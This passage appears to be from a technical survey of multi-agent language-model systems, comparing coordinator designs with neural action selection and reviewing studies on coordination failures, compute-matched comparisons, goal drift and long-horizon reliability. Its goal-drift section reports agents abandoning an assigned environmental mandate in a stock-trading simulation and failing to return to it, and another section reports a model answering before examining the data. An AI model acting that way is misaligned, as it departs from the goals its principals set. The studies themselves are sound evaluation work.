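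Cisek disagrees with Redgrave and colleagues about where selection happens in this hierarchy. The parallel loops between the basal ganglia and the frontal cortex could allow selection at several levels, with one loop holding a goal in memory while another releases a new movement.

A robot with a planner can divide its commitments the same way. If the planner stores "pass the cup on the left", the faster policy can replan at every step without changing sides. Without a stored goal, the robot has to stay consistent by executing long chunks of actions or tying each new movement to the previous one, and both make it slower to react.

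## Coordinators and subagents in language-model agents

A language-model agent runs a language model in a loop. On each turn, the model reads its context, which holds the instructions and a record of the work so far. It then either calls a tool, such as a web search, or gives its final answer. A single agent does the whole task in one loop, while a multi-agent system runs several loops on the same task and needs a way to divide the work among them. In many systems, another language model, called the coordinator, assigns the work. It acts as a central arbiter but works with text instead of saliences.

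### Splitting, delegating and merging

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a typical design.

1. The lead agent analyzes the request and saves a plan outside its context, because the system cuts the context off beyond 200,000 tokens.
2. It creates subagents and gives each one an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on its task.
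3. The subagents search in parallel, each with its own context, and return only their findings.
4. The lead agent combines the findings and either creates more subagents or stops.
5. A separate agent adds the citations.

Delegation works badly if the instructions are vague. In an early version, the lead agent asked its subagents to research "the semiconductor shortage". One studied the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead agent couldn't correct them because it had to wait until they had all finished. In the system described in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a subagent can return control to the coordinator before it finishes. The coordinator can then revise the subagent's instructions and resume it with its history intact, start another subagent, or end the work.

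In a decentralized system, the agents send messages to one another over several rounds until they agree or vote. Like full mutual inhibition, this takes more links than a central arbiter does. Another weakness of debate is that pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view, according to evidence cited in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

Subagents compete when they edit the same file, but not when they only read. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, parallel agents that all wrote code made conflicting choices about style and unusual cases. The designs that worked let one agent make the changes while others searched, reviewed or advised. Similarly, in the two-resource problem, two scouts could look for food and water at the same time, but the agent would still have only one body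 to walk with.

### Salience, gating and persistence in text

A coordinator has no explicit salience for each subtask. Support for a subtask comes from the wording of the request, the plan and the results so far, which the model weighs internally. A designer can't check the saliences separately from the competition, as they could in the GPR model, and mostly has to adjust the text. Anthropic added rules about effort to its prompts: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Earlier versions had sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple query.

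A coordinator gates its subagents by choosing which ones to start and which of their findings to include in the answer. Pausing and resuming a subagent is the closest match to gating in the GPR model, where a gate can block a controller without erasing its internal state.

The written plan provides persistence, much like a goal held in gated working memory. But *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may not follow its plan, and that a final check may find the deviation only after much wasted effort. Its remedy is a second agent trained to detect and correct drift during the run, similar to the supervisor Maes gave her network.

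Stopping rules handle release, and they often fail. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and sorted the failures into 14 types, four of which concern continuing or stopping.

| Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| Not recognizing that the task is complete | 12.4% |
| Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
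| Stopping too early | 6.2% |

Together they account for about 42% of the failures. Most of the runs used GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have replaced, so the exact shares are out of date. The shares also depend on how the agent system is designed. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), repeated steps and lost conversation history depend on a shared process and don't arise in the same form when each agent keeps its own private context.

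### Routers that choose a model

A router that sends each request to one of several models is a simpler central arbiter. It picks one complete model to handle the whole request, unlike the token routers inside a mixture-of-experts model.

Knowing which model a request needs is difficult. Cognition let a small, fast model, SWE-1.5, consult the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it was stuck. Yan reports that the small model wasn't good enough at recognizing when to ask or what to ask. The arrangement worked better between two strong models, where the choice depended on which was better at a particular job, such as debugging or writing tests. This is Cognition's account of its own product, without a controlled comparison.

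Training an arbiter doesn't guarantee sensible choices either. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) examined two systems that learn which agent design to use for each problem. One of them, MaAS, ran on GPT-5, and the designs then differed so little in accuracy that its controller had little to learn from. On a web research test, 74.2% of its activations were a single trivial call. This resembles routing collapse in mixture-of-experts models, although here the controller was favoring the cheapest option. On a set of hard science questions, its choices stayed close to their nearly even starting distribution. The other system used debate more often on those science questions (84.9%) than on a harder mathematics test (79.2%).

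### One agent or several

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared the designs using the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. The table gives average success rates for five of the sets.

| Tasks | Single agent | Coordinator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
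| Finding information on the web (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

On the sixth set, command-line tasks, the coordinator scored 27.8% and the single agent 34.4%.

The large differences come from how well a task divides. In financial analysis, one subagent can study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the coordinator then combines the results. To craft a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone and crafts the wall. When the task was divided, the coordinator assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three agents, although only the third had useful work to do.

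A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a team of peers took 26.1, and a coordinated team took 27.7. The average budget of 4,800 tokens therefore allowed about 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and 170 for the coordinated team. The paper also reports that single agents had about three times as much success per token as either kind of team. That doesn't fit with equal token budgets and similar average success, so the turn counts are a safer guide to the overhead of coordination.

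Kim and colleagues report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 among independent agents whose outputs were joined together, and by 4.4 among agents under a coordinator. However, these factors are estimates of extra work, based on the text the agents produced. The teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent.

The best-supported statistical result is that adding agents brings little or no benefit once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is approximate, since a team of peers gained 3.5 points on Workbench over a single-agent baseline of 62.9%. If the threshold holds for newer models, teams will help on fewer tasks as single agents improve. The experiment's software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks per configuration, and its budget of 4,800 tokens is tiny compared with runs that use millions.

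### Is the gain just a larger budget?

Anthropic reported that a team of agents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed the same model working alone by 90.2% on an internal research test. But its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its single agents about four times as many. In a related web-browsing test, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The comparison between the team and the single agent therefore doesn't separate the effect of coordination from the effect of using more tokens.

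Newer studies that control for computation mostly find no advantage for teams. *PACE*, a 2026 synthesis unrelated to the robot method of the same name described earlier, collects 114 comparisons that control the amount of reasoning. Multi-agent systems scored 0.012 lower on average. In one of its sources, teams scored 0.077 higher when each model had 100 tokens for reasoning, but single agents scored higher with 500 tokens or more. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared one agent with a team of planner, executor and critic. The team scored 0.015 higher with equal numbers of model calls, a difference well within chance, and only tied with the single agent when it used two to three times as much computation.

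*SwarmBench* (2026) is one exception. A coordinated group did better on three of four tasks than a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent, even though the single agent kept revising its work until it had spent as much as the group.

Some of the advantage comes from the limited context of each agent, which newer models relax. *OrchBench* (2026) simulated coordination plans with different limits.

| Context per agent | Quality, single agent | Quality, multiple agents |
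|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 0.423 | 0.725 |
| 32,000 tokens | 0.649 | 0.821 |
| 64,000 tokens | 0.792 | 0.852 |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.852 | 0.859 |

The multi-agent systems lose almost all of their lead in quality but remain much faster at every size, so parallel work can save time even when it no longer improves the answer.

A coordinator can also make a model persist by dividing its task into subtasks. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on data analysis, where it often answered before looking at the data. To check whether orchestration helped only by using more computation, the experimenters made a single agent continue until it had used as many model calls as the orchestrated one. The single agent typically took one action and then repeated an answer until it reached the limit. In 50% to 86% of runs, that answer was the one it had given before looking at the data.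 On one test, 5% of the extended single-agent runs used the web, compared with 98% of the orchestrated runs.

Steps in programming depend heavily on one another. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, recommends using a single agent for programming unless the task has a clear phase of broad, parallel exploration.

### Goal drift

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents keep their goals over more than 100,000 tokens of context when something pulls them toward other goals. None of the comparisons above tests this. They define goal drift as a departure from an agent's neutral baseline behavior when it faces competing goals or has just pursued another goal as a means to an end. Every agent they tested drifted to some degree, and drifted more under adversarial pressure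 and in settings that required long-term adaptation.

The test took place in a simulated stock market. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) summarizes the two ways an agent could drift from its goal. It could act against the goal, for instance by buying profitable stocks that violated an environmental mandate. More often it drifted by inaction, and after being told to return to the environmental goal, it failed to sell the polluting stocks it already held.

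Drift by inaction looks like too much persistence, since the agent continues a course of action after the reason for it has gone. Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents become more prone to copying patterns as their context grows. The context preserves the original instruction, but it also accumulates examples of the agent's past actions. If the context records 40 bites in a row, the pattern favors another bite even when the instruction is now to drink.

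The 2025 results are for models that have since been replaced, so they don't measure how much current models drift. The problem persists, though, and *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which builds on the same code, again argues that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two failures that a single drift score would combine. In commitment drift, the intention is missing from later contexts. In binding drift, the intention and the objects it refers to are both present, but the model loses the connection between them. For example, an agent told to cancel one of two similar orders might remember the instruction but cancel the wrong order. Saving and restoring the plan would help with commitment drift, but not with this error, because the agent still has the instruction.

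An agent can also keep the right goal but stop before reaching it. *Push Your Agent* (2026) measures whether agents continue until an outside check confirms that they have completed a required number of items. Even the stronger commercial agents it tested had difficulty reaching high counts. These products include hidden prompts and retry rules, so a failure may come from the surrounding software as well as the model.

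### Businesses that lose the thread

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested the coherence of language-model agents on a long task whose individual steps are easy. The agent runs a simulated vending machine by ordering goods, tracking stock and setting prices. Performance often deteriorated over long runs.

It didn't deteriorate smoothly, though. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, notes that capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a "meltdown" loop from which it rarely recovered. The collapses weren't clearly related to when the context filled up, so a larger context alone is unlikely to prevent them, even though it helped in the simulated coordination plans. The survey also warns that context compaction, which shortens an agent's history to make room, can remove what was keeping the agent on course.

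Newer simulations make the business harder to run. *AutoVend* (2026) has one agent manage 20 sites from a shared warehouse and charges for every visit. The charge penalizes an agent that switches sites too often, as the walk between food and water does. Vending-Bench 2 extends the original to a simulated year, and a related version adds competing agents.

### Consistent and erratic error

A low average score can come from an agent that reliably does the wrong thing or from one that does something different each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates these by running a model repeatedly and dividing its error into two parts:

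error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part and variance the erratic part. The paper calls the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence".

In the two-resource problem with a three-step walk, the break-even meal is six bites. Suppose one agent always takes three bites and another takes three or nine with equal probability. Both have an average squared error of 9. The first agent's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second averages six bites, the right number, so its error is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1. A larger margin for switching would correct the first agent, but the second needs less randomness.

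The kind of harm to expect also depends on whether variance or bias dominates an agent's failures. The paper compares variance-dominated failures to industrial accidents and bias-dominated ones to the steady pursuit of a wrong objective. In its synthetic test, variance came to dominate as models grew larger. This suggests that a more capable model's remaining errors need not be consistent, although a synthetic test can't establish the pattern for deployed agents.

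In Vending-Bench, agents usually make a profit but sometimes melt down, so results vary widely between runs. During a meltdown, though, the agent may be stuck in one repetitive pattern. Error-incoherence across runs therefore doesn't measure how steadily the agent behaves within each run.

### What time horizons measure

The best-known evidence that agents can now carry out long tasks comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR defines a model's time horizon as how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reports 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) reports 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the newer figure is best read as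 a lower bound. A correction in March 2026 reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable.

Even so, the increase is large. An agent that lost track of its task every few minutes could hardly complete work that takes a person a day or two, so early failures such as those in Vending-Bench are a poor guide to what current models can do.

A long horizon doesn't show that an agent has stable goals. The horizon measures how long a person would need for the task, and the agent may finish much sooner. Completing the task shows only that the agent reached the assigned result, not whether it would have kept to that goal if a rival goal had appeared, or returned to it after a detour, as the stock-trading test required. *Work Agents* (2026) likewise separates an agent's ability to sustain many steps from the question of when it may consider its responsibility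 finished.

An agent with a 16-hour horizon at a 50% success rate still fails about half of the tasks that take a human 16 hours. Under the simplifying assumption that the chance of failure is the same for every hour of human work, it would complete a 40-hour task only 18% of the time. The horizon also does not show whether the failures are consistent or erratic.

A better test of goal stability would introduce a competing goal during a long task and repeat the run many times. Testers would still have to decide which changes in behavior count as drift, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no standard criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities after new information. For example, an agent that leaves a dry water source to look for another has kept its goal, but its movements alone could look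 the same as those of an agent that has forgotten it was thirsty.
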